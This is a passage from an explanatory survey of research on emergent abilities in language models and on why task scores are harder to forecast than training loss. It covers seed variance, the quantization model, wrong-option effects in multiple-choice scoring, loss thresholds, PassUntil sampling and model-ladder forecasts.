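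The jump is steep, but the measurement makes it look somewhat steeper. After the first few hundred steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so any gradual change between them doesn't show. Plotting probability on a linear axis also hides early progress. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat, even though the loss on that token has fallen by 6.9 nats.

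Baherwani and colleagues studied prompts one at a time because they found that scores on different prompts for the same task jump at different times. The average over many prompts would rise more gradually, just as the average grade on a test does when its questions cross the halfway mark at different model sizes.

Baherwani and colleagues also investigated what changed inside the models. In a transformer, each *attention head* computes how much weight to give to each earlier token. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that got it right and recorded these attention weights. They then ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, replacing the attention weights in selected heads with the recorded ones and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

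Changing the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the missing performance. In the number-repetition test, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already do most of the remaining computation but did not attend to the right tokens.

Artificial tasks allowed a more direct test, because the researchers knew the right attention pattern in advance. In one task, each output bit depended on whether a few particular input bits had an odd or even sum. Transformers learned the outputs in sudden steps, and the order varied with the random seed. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the relevant bits, the long plateaus disappeared and training succeeded almost immediately.

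Neither intervention would have helped forecast the ability, because the first requires a later checkpoint that already has it and the second requires the solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that changes inside a network and changes in its behaviour can happen at different times and need not be equally abrupt. In grokking, for instance, a network builds a general solution while it still relies on memorised answers.

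A sudden gain during training also does not always produce a sudden gain with scale. All of the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models jumped on the repetition test during training, but they all had the ability by the end, so a plot of the finished models would be flat between those sizes. A jump with scale can appear at sizes where models tend to gain the ability near the end of training, because a slightly smaller model may finish training before it gains the ability, while a slightly larger one gains it in time.

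Sudden events can even have predictable times. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The number of training updates before these heads appear closely follows a formula in the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$:

$$U = e^{13.54}\,B^{-0.470}\,C^{-0.589}$$

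The formula gives about 18,000 updates for a batch size of 16 and a context of 64 tokens, but only about 700 for a batch size of 512 and a context of 1,024. It fits well ($R^2 = 0.968$), and its parameters are averages over three seeds on six configurations. It does not include model size, so it can't predict which models will acquire an ability that smaller ones lack.

### Many small jumps in one smooth loss

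Ganguli and colleagues argued that performance on a single task can change suddenly while the overall loss changes smoothly. The loss can stay smooth even if every ability arrives suddenly, as long as there are very many abilities and they arrive at different scales. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out the mathematics in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list, and a model has either learned it or not.

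They also assume that models learn the most frequently used quanta first. If $p_k$ is the share of predictions that need the $k$-th quantum, then

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Let the loss on those predictions be $b$ before the model learns the quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

For large $n$, the part above $a$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, and the result is a power law like the ones developers observe.

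The next table uses $\alpha = 1$, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and follows the 20th quantum.

| Quanta learned | Average loss | Loss where the 20th quantum is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.135 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.037 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0 |

The average loss roughly halves with each doubling, including the one from 16 to 32. Learning the 20th quantum lowers the average by only 0.0015. But on the predictions that need it, the loss falls from 1 to 0 in one step, and no change of metric would make that progress gradual.

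Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on the task being tested falls gradually. But in the quantization model, only the average loss over many tasks has to fall gradually. A narrow task may depend on a single quantum, so its loss may drop suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset that works this way, with 500 small puzzles that appeared at different frequencies. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and their average loss followed a power law. In Pythia language models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one scale, but the loss on most tokens improved at several. This fits the theory if most predictions depend on several quanta, but with that allowance the theory can fit almost any curve. Michaud and colleagues say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth underlying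 process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

In a larger study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 realistic training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, fell over a limited stretch of training, and levelled off again. The drop came early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and the researchers could reconstruct the shape of the overall loss curve from the distribution of these times alone. The same held when they varied data or model size instead of the number of training steps.

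These results support the idea that a smooth average hides more localised learning, but they don't prove that the learning is discrete. Wang and colleagues fitted each token with an S-shaped curve, which can be steep or shallow, and described this as a simple way to extract the main drop from noisy data. Predicting one token in its context is also much narrower than having an ability. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

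If the theory is right, someone who could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text could work out its place in the order, and so the scale at which a model should learn it. But the method Michaud and colleagues used to find quanta grouped tokens that a small trained model already predicted confidently and correctly, so it could find only skills the model had, and a forecaster needs to know about the ones it lacks. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, add that the groups often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent.

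### How much luck matters on ordinary benchmarks

On standard benchmarks, the random seed usually makes little difference. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models from nine more seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds except in two of the 50 runs, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss. On the harder tests every model scored at about chance level, so those tests couldn't have revealed any clusters in the scores.

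Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights, and these models' scores were also close together. On most of the 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation was less than one percentage point. It would have been 45 points if half the models had scored 0% and half 90%.

However, luck can affect which questions a model gets right while barely changing its total score on a benchmark with thousands of questions. In the Pythia runs, models of the same size but with different seeds agreed only moderately in their answers, at around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The repetition test used a single prompt, so luck could not average out across questions.

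The order in which abilities appear is also fairly regular. Liu and colleagues tracked 91 simple tasks in models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when it first passed a fixed accuracy, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 between models. Wang and colleagues show example tokens whose loss drops at similar times in three runs with different seeds. Both results are compatible with the Pythia experiments, because any one ability can vary considerably even when the overall order is broadly stable. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far apart to show small differences in timing.

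The evidence for two clusters comes mainly from tests where models must go beyond their training examples or learn a particular format, and from models much smaller than today's leading ones. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. The clusters are real in the cases they studied, but nobody knows how common they are among the abilities developers most want to forecast.

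### The chance of success as a smooth measure

Emergence could still be predictable even if all of these results hold. If the chance of acquiring an ability rises gradually with scale, that chance is itself a smooth measure that could be used for forecasting. Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which one predicts separately how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run will perform.

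Measuring the chance of success takes many training runs. Estimating a 30% chance to within ten percentage points either way takes about 80 runs, at the usual 95% confidence. If the chance is 1%, a researcher needs about 300 runs to be 95% sure of seeing even one success. Small tests have the same problem of resolution, but here each extra observation requires a new model instead of another question.

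Running many seeds is practical for small transformers. An addition run took up to six hours on one graphics processor, so 200 seeds took at most 1,200 processor-hours for each size. Language models need far more compute. The ten 7-billion-parameter runs used about $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ estimate, more than a quarter of the compute for the largest GPT-3, and ten runs are too few to measure a small probability with any precision.

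Even unlimited runs would not reveal an ability in models that lack the capacity for it. The one-layer counting models failed at length 60 with every seed, and a success rate of zero doesn't show how many more layers a model needs. For models with enough capacity, the method could work as long as the chance of success keeps rising with scale.

Developers generally train a model of the largest size only once, so even a good estimate of the chance that a run produces an ability, say 60%, would leave them uncertain whether theirs will. If tests show that one model lacks a dangerous ability, another of the same size, trained on the same data with a different seed, might still have it.

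## Why a predictable training loss does not give predictable task scores

Developers can forecast a model's training loss from runs that use thousands of times less compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. But that loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, while a task score depends on the probabilities the model gives to a few particular answers.

Training loss and task scores are related, since a model with a loss of $\ell$ on an answer gives that answer a probability of $e^{-\ell}$. But as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, $\ell$ is not the training loss. Models predict some documents much better than others, and a test question may resemble nothing in the training data. So even a perfect forecast of the training loss does not determine the loss on a given answer. On a multiple-choice test,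 the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers.

### One question, from log likelihood to accuracy

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation.

The calculation starts with the log likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it out of everything it could write next. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself, $p^{\text{Vocab}}$. Next, the tester ignores everything except the listed options and works out the right answer's share of what remains:

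$$p^{\text{Choices}}(\text{right}) = \frac{p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{right})}{\sum_i p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{option } i)}$$

Finally, the question scores 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

On a question with two options, a small model might give the right option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, with the other 0.97 going to text that matches neither option. A larger model might give the right option 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05.

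| Stage | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood of the right option | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Right option's share of the two | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is twice as likely as the smaller one to write the right answer, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of the wrong option rose even more. This could happen if a model learns what kind of answer fits a question before it learns which answer is correct. For example, once it has learned that the answer should be a metal, it gives every metal on the list a higher probability.

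Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step from log likelihood to accuracy weakens the score's correlation with training compute. They tested five families of public models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated the correlation for each question across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log likelihood of the right answer. Converting log likelihoods to probabilities doesn't change the order of the models, so their rank correlations stayed the same. Using the right answer's share of the total probability of the listed options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and converting those shares to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

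A score can be predictable even when it doesn't correlate with compute. If every model gets a question right, for example, accuracy on that question has no correlation with compute, but the next model's answer is easy to predict. This mainly affects the accuracy figures. The fall from 90% to 40% occurs before answers are graded as right or wrong, while the score is still continuous, so all-or-nothing grading can't be the cause.

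### Why the Brier score does not repair this

Switching to the Brier score removed the jumps from LaMDA's multiple-choice results in 2023, but the score is poorly suited to forecasting. It is calculated from the options' shares, and most of the predictability is lost when probabilities are converted into shares. In the example above, the right answer becomes more probable, yet the squared gap between 1 and its share rises from 0.11 to 0.31. A lower Brier score is better, so the score gets worse along with accuracy.

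Schaeffer and colleagues found that replacing the shares with Brier scores had little or no effect on the correlations with compute. The Brier score can make a curve look smoother, but a forecaster still needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

With more than two options, task scores also depend on how the wrong options divide the remaining probability. Suppose the right option on a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model is correct, and its Brier score summed over all the options is 0.48. If a single wrong option has the whole 0.6, the model is incorrect and scores 0.72. Even an exact prediction of the right option's probability would therefore not be enough to predict the accuracy or the Brier score. With four options, that probability determines the accuracy only if it is above one half, which makes the model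 correct, or below one quarter, which makes it incorrect.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because accuracy depends on which option has the higher probability on each question. For example, if the right option has a probability of 0.04 on each of four two-option questions and the wrong option has 0.03, the model gets all four right. If the wrong option instead has 0.06 on two questions and 0 on the other two, its average is still 0.03, but the model gets only two right.

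One suggested remedy is to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. This may be feasible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. It is not yet clear whether anyone can extrapolate such noisy trends.

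### Opposite trends within one test

Competition from wrong options can also make scores fall before they rise, and if this happens on only some questions, the average may barely move. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks where performance stays flat and then improves sharply. They grouped each task's questions by how well the models below the jump did on them, then plotted each group separately using a version of the Brier score that depends only on the right option's share of the probability.

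As compute increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell, and then kept rising. Below the jump, these trends roughly cancelled out, and average performance began to climb at about the point where performance on the easiest questions stopped falling. The invented accuracies below illustrate this, with half the questions in each group.

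| Model, from small to large | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 42% | 8% | 25% |
| 4 | 55% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 70% | 40% | 55% |

Wu and Lo explain the hard questions using earlier work on distractors, which are easier tasks that a model learns first and that lead it to the wrong answer. In one of their examples, the model must say where heat *doesn't* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", and small models gave it an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". But they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", and overlooking the negation doesn't explain that. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent,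 a pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

Sorting the questions into easy and hard groups may itself produce part of the pattern. Suppose all the models below the jump share a bias, such as favouring a certain letter, that strengthens with size. Scores will rise on the questions where the bias happens to give the right answer, which end up in the easy group, and fall on the rest, which end up in the hard group, while the average stays near chance. When larger models start to use knowledge instead, they may get some of the easy questions wrong, and the easy group's score will dip.

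Whatever the cause, the separate groups contain information that the flat average hides. To use it for forecasting, Wu and Lo fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the scale at which accuracy jumps. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method forecast the rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not.

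But they had located the jump by eye, using the larger models' results, and had chosen the shapes of the curves to suit those results. For the easy questions they used a fifth-degree polynomial, which can bend several times. Someone in 2021 with only the small models would have had to guess both that a jump was near and that such a flexible curve was appropriate. The continuous score they used also smoothed the results on a Persian question-answering task, but MMLU and arithmetic still showed a sharp rise.

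### Averages over many tasks

Forecasts tend to work better for an average over many different tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They found that the average error rate on a set of tasks followed a simple curve in the model's loss $L$ on a fixed sample of web text:

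$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate that models approach when their loss is very high, and $k$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the data. They predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks to within one percentage point by forecasting its loss and converting that to an error rate. Training the model took about 20 times as much compute as all the runs used for the forecast combined.

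This is consistent with the problem of wrong options, because a curve fitted directly to the average error already includes their effect. The forecast works as long as that effect keeps changing in the same way. Averaging over tasks also lets a better result than expected on one task offset a worse result on another. Gadre and colleagues say that errors on individual tasks can be hard to predict.

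Averaging also makes the forecast less useful for anticipating new abilities, because a jump of 17 points on one of the 17 tasks raises the average by only one point, no more than the forecast's margin of error. Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from an initial 46, keeping those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models had scored ten points or more above chance. This rule would exclude any task that small models can't do at all. Even with these tasks, they included a 1.4-billion-parameter model when fitting the error curve, which brought the total compute to about 11 times what they had used to fit the loss.

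Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks and looked at each one separately. They distinguished six kinds of curve:

| Kind | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves and closely follows a simple formula |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
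| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It improves along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate |

Only 18 of the tasks (39%) were predictable in this sense. The breakthrough curves are the ones that look like emergent abilities, so a sudden jump is one of several ways a task can be unpredictable.

The 39% figure counts the tasks on which a simple formula fits well once all the results are in. It is not a success rate for forecasts, because a good fit in hindsight is easier to achieve than a correct prediction. However, the models were small by current standards, and a task with no trend at that size might show one in larger models. Lourie and colleagues also say that better techniques might overcome some of the difficulties.

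The same task can show a predictable trend in one test setup but not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two groups' results on ten tasks. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, had a nonmonotonic curve in one set of results and a predictable one in the other. The two groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed a trend in one set but not in the other, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses for it to be visible. Lourie and colleagues excluded another of the ten tasks because the test software used in one study had contained an incorrect answer key.

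The choice of validation text, the text on which researchers measure the loss, can matter just as much. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when the validation text also came from C4. When Lourie and colleagues measured the same models' loss on computer code instead, the order reversed, although the CoQA scores had not changed. The likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on RedPajama can reach a low loss on code while still fairly weak at English conversation, so the C4 models look better at any given loss on code.

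### Equal loss, similar abilities

If researchers keep the training data fixed, the link between loss and task performance becomes much tighter. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints from models with different sizes, designs and training settings. They compared each model's loss on general text, $L_x$, with its loss on the right answers to test questions, $L_y$, and found that the two were related by a shifted power law:

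$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach on the two kinds of text, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the model size, the context length or the optimiser settings hardly changed the curve, and neither did replacing a transformer (Llama) with Mamba, a design that doesn't use attention. Changing the training data changed the curve a lot. The next table shows four of the models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages selected for their educational content.

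| Training data | Design | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 |

Two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but one predicts the MMLU answers far better than the other. A developer who changes the training data between the small runs and the large one therefore can't assume that the relationship between loss and task scores still holds.

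Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this link the *perplexity-capability correspondence* (perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss) and use it to choose between model designs. In one experiment they compared two positions for the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. On several tasks that small models could already partly do, accuracy followed the same curve against loss for both designs. A developer can therefore choose the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities come with that loss. Lourie and colleagues say those abilities are often impossible to predict.

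They also show that forecasts of the loss itself can be unreliable at larger scales. When they fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out. The losses of such small models are too far above the lowest possible loss to determine its value.

The correspondence is only approximate. The two FineWeb-Edu models in the table have the same loss, 2.90, on held-out text from that collection, but their losses on the answers to ARC-Easy, another science test, are 5.27 and 5.73, which is a factor of about 1.6 in probability. Chance can matter more. For example, the partly reset models that Zhao and colleagues trained fell into groups by MMLU score that were not visible in their training losses.

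Most of the evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues also concerns the loss on right answers, so it leaves out the wrong options. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the right answers followed the power law as closely as on other tests. That smooth loss didn't show when accuracy would start to rise.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared their training loss with their scores on twelve tasks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

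On eight of the tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Du and colleagues suggest that these tasks are simply harder. They propose to define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If 0 stands for the score from guessing, the score is

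$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls.

Scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so the curve has more of a bend than a jump. But extrapolating from the flat part would still miss the improvement, which means a score can be unpredictable without rising especially sharply.

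To check whether the grading caused the bend, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 0.25 ($0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$). A model that always picks one letter with complete confidence averages 1.5, so it can halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. A forecaster who saw only this fall might mistake it for progress on the exam.

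The threshold has other possible explanations. On MMLU and C-Eval, it may partly reflect the point at which models learn to answer with a letter, as in the runs by Madaan and colleagues. That can't explain the threshold on GSM8K, where models write out their reasoning and a final answer. But Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, so the scoring could have contributed to the threshold there.

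### Abilities at a loss nobody has reached

If a forecaster knew $\eta$, a scaling law would show roughly how large a model must be to cross it. For a fixed amount of data, Du and colleagues use $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The loss reaches the threshold when

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

It is hard to find $\eta$ before any model has crossed it. Suppose that every existing model trained on some dataset has a loss of 2.3 or more, and a developer correctly forecasts that the next one will reach 2.0. The existing models all score at chance on three tasks. The first task has a threshold of 2.2, the second has a threshold of 1.9, and no language model will ever manage the third. The next model will improve only on the first task, but the developer can't tell this from the existing models' scores because they are at chance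 on all three.

The correspondence between loss and ability implies that any two models with a loss of 2.0 on this data will have similar abilities, but somebody has to train and test one of them to find out what those abilities are. The value of 2.2 from the experiments by Du and colleagues doesn't necessarily apply to this data, because losses on different data or with different tokenisers aren't directly comparable. Du and colleagues also warn that there may be no new thresholds at larger scales.

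The developer would need a measurement on the task itself that changes before the loss falls to the threshold. Madaan and colleagues got such an early signal from the cloze version of MMLU, which has no answer letters.

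## Measures used to forecast task scores before a model is trained

A developer who knows the next model's training loss in advance still has to guess which tasks that model will be able to do. To reduce the guesswork, researchers look for a *smooth proxy*, a measure that changes gradually with scale and helps to predict a task score that doesn't. Plenty of measures change gradually, but a forecaster can use one only if it passes three tests:

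- It changes measurably in models that still fail the task.
- Its trend continues at scales larger than those used to fit it.
- Its link to the task score still holds at the larger scale.

No one knows how training loss relates to the task score at losses that no model has reached. Accuracy is the task score itself, but it gives no signal while it stays at chance level. The Brier score can improve early for the wrong reason, as it did in the MMLU results of Du and colleagues.

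### Pass rates on programming problems

OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval used the *pass rate*, the share of a model's sampled programs that work. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will nearly always fail a single attempt, but with enough samples a developer can tell it apart from a model that succeeds once in 5,000. For a set of problems $P$ and training compute $C$, OpenAI found an approximate power law:

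$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over the problems, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. OpenAI fitted the law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The law predicts the average *logarithm* of the pass rate, which does not determine the share of attempts that succeed. For example, two problems with pass rates of 50% and 0.1% have the same average logarithm as two problems that each have a pass rate of 2.2%, but the average pass rate is 25% for the first pair and 2.2% for the second. The average logarithm gives a better estimate of the average pass rate when the problems are about equally hard, as they roughly were within each of OpenAI's six difficulty groups. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for the others except the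 easiest.

OpenAI suspected that the same law holds for all the problems, including the 15 hardest ones it had left out, but it couldn't check this where pass rates were too low to estimate.

Even where the pass rate can be measured, its trend may not continue. OpenAI notes that larger models sometimes do worse on an individual HumanEval problem, and its Hindsight Neglect example shows that a falling trend can also reverse.

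OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for more abilities before future large training runs. But it never disclosed the full method behind the HumanEval forecast, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out, so other researchers had to work out their own.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

The first open attempt came from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until $r$ of them pass. If this takes $K$ samples, the estimated success rate is

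$$PU = \frac{r}{K}$$

Easy problems need only a few samples, which leaves more computing time for the hard ones. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 and gave up on a problem after about 100,000 samples. With this many attempts, they could measure success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models.

Stopping after one success gives a crude estimate. If the true success rate is one in 1,000, the estimates average about seven in 1,000, because occasional early successes pull the average up. Waiting for two successes lowers the average to about two in 1,000. Averaging over many problems makes the result less noisy but doesn't remove the bias.

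To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assumed that the success rate depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

$$PU \approx \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same formula to explain jumps in exact match. If it holds, a plot of $\log(-\log PU)$ against $\log N$ is a straight line. The models tested had 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one series trained on code alone and another on code mixed with general text. Results from the sizes up to 1.5 billion were used to forecast the largest model's success rates. The formula was fitted both to the average over all problems and to each problem separately. For hard problems with too few successes to fit, the loss on a reference solution was predicted and then converted to a success rate, using the relationship measured on easier problems.

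| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the forecast from individual problems was off by 0.05% of the actual value. On Emoji Movie, a task often cited as an emergent ability, the same method was off by 19%, and the simpler fit to the average was more accurate.

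The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute, since Hu and colleagues scaled the training data in proportion to model size. It still failed nearly every attempt at the two BIG-Bench tasks. PassUntil clearly detects progress in models that would score zero on an ordinary test, but this experiment didn't follow any task through the steep part of its curve.

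Hu and colleagues also found tasks that don't fit the formula. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success accelerated relative to the expected straight line. They call this *accelerated emergence*, and they fitted curves to it afterwards rather than predicting it. On the other three tasks, some of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 samples.

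Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several ways of solving a problem, and that one that is useless in small models may improve faster than the rest as models grow. Suppose one method's success rate rises from 0.03% to 0.6% when a model grows tenfold. The formula then forecasts about 4% after another tenfold increase. A second method, with a success rate of 0.25% in the larger model, could reach 55% after the same increase if it follows the same formula with a higher exponent. A forecaster who measured the small models correctly would still miss this jump. Hu and colleagues say their test of this explanation was superficial, and nobody has yet identified the competing methods inside the models.

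### From compute to task loss to accuracy

PassUntil isn't suitable for multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, which hides small improvements. For these tests, several groups have first predicted the loss on the right answers from the scale of the training run, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports using this approach for ARC Challenge. Meta's researchers extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the accuracy of their largest model. But they had fitted the S-shaped curve partly to Llama 2, an earlier generation of models trained with more compute than the small runs, which helped them estimate the accuracy that goes with a low loss. A developer building the first models of their kind would not have data from an older generation.

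A later study, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), forecast the scores of two larger models using only small models of the same design, trained on the same data. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The small models formed a "ladder" of 16, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. Together they used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. By the $6ND$ estimate, the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

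Their proxy is the *task loss*, the negative log likelihood of the right answer divided by its length in bytes. They predict it from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

An S-shaped curve then gives the accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

All letters except $L$, $N$ and $D$ are constants fitted separately for each task. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder runs. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, partly because the ladder models were too small to do well on some tasks.

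For both target models, the forecasts were within two percentage points on four of eight tasks, including MMLU. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. The forecasts were worst on ARC Challenge, at about 17% below the actual accuracy.

Some of these failures could have been anticipated, because forecasts tended to be worse for tasks where the largest ladder model's task loss fluctuated a lot between its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, the correlation between this fluctuation and the error of the S-shaped curve was 0.82. A developer can measure the fluctuation before the large run and treat forecasts for noisy tasks with more caution.

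The task loss ignores the wrong options, although Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to those options. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes them, but it made the forecasts worse on several tasks. On MMLU, the error grew from about 1% to about 20% of the actual accuracy. A measure can include information that determines a score and still forecast the score poorly if that information is hard to extrapolate.

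The ladder's success also depends on the question format. Bhagia and colleagues compared the losses on the answer texts, much as in the cloze version of MMLU, where small models do better than chance. They left the version with answer letters for future work because models can't do that task until they have several billion parameters, and the largest ladder model had 1.3 billion. Their accurate MMLU forecast therefore covers gradual improvement in ranking answers, not the sudden gain when models learn to choose a letter.

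### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

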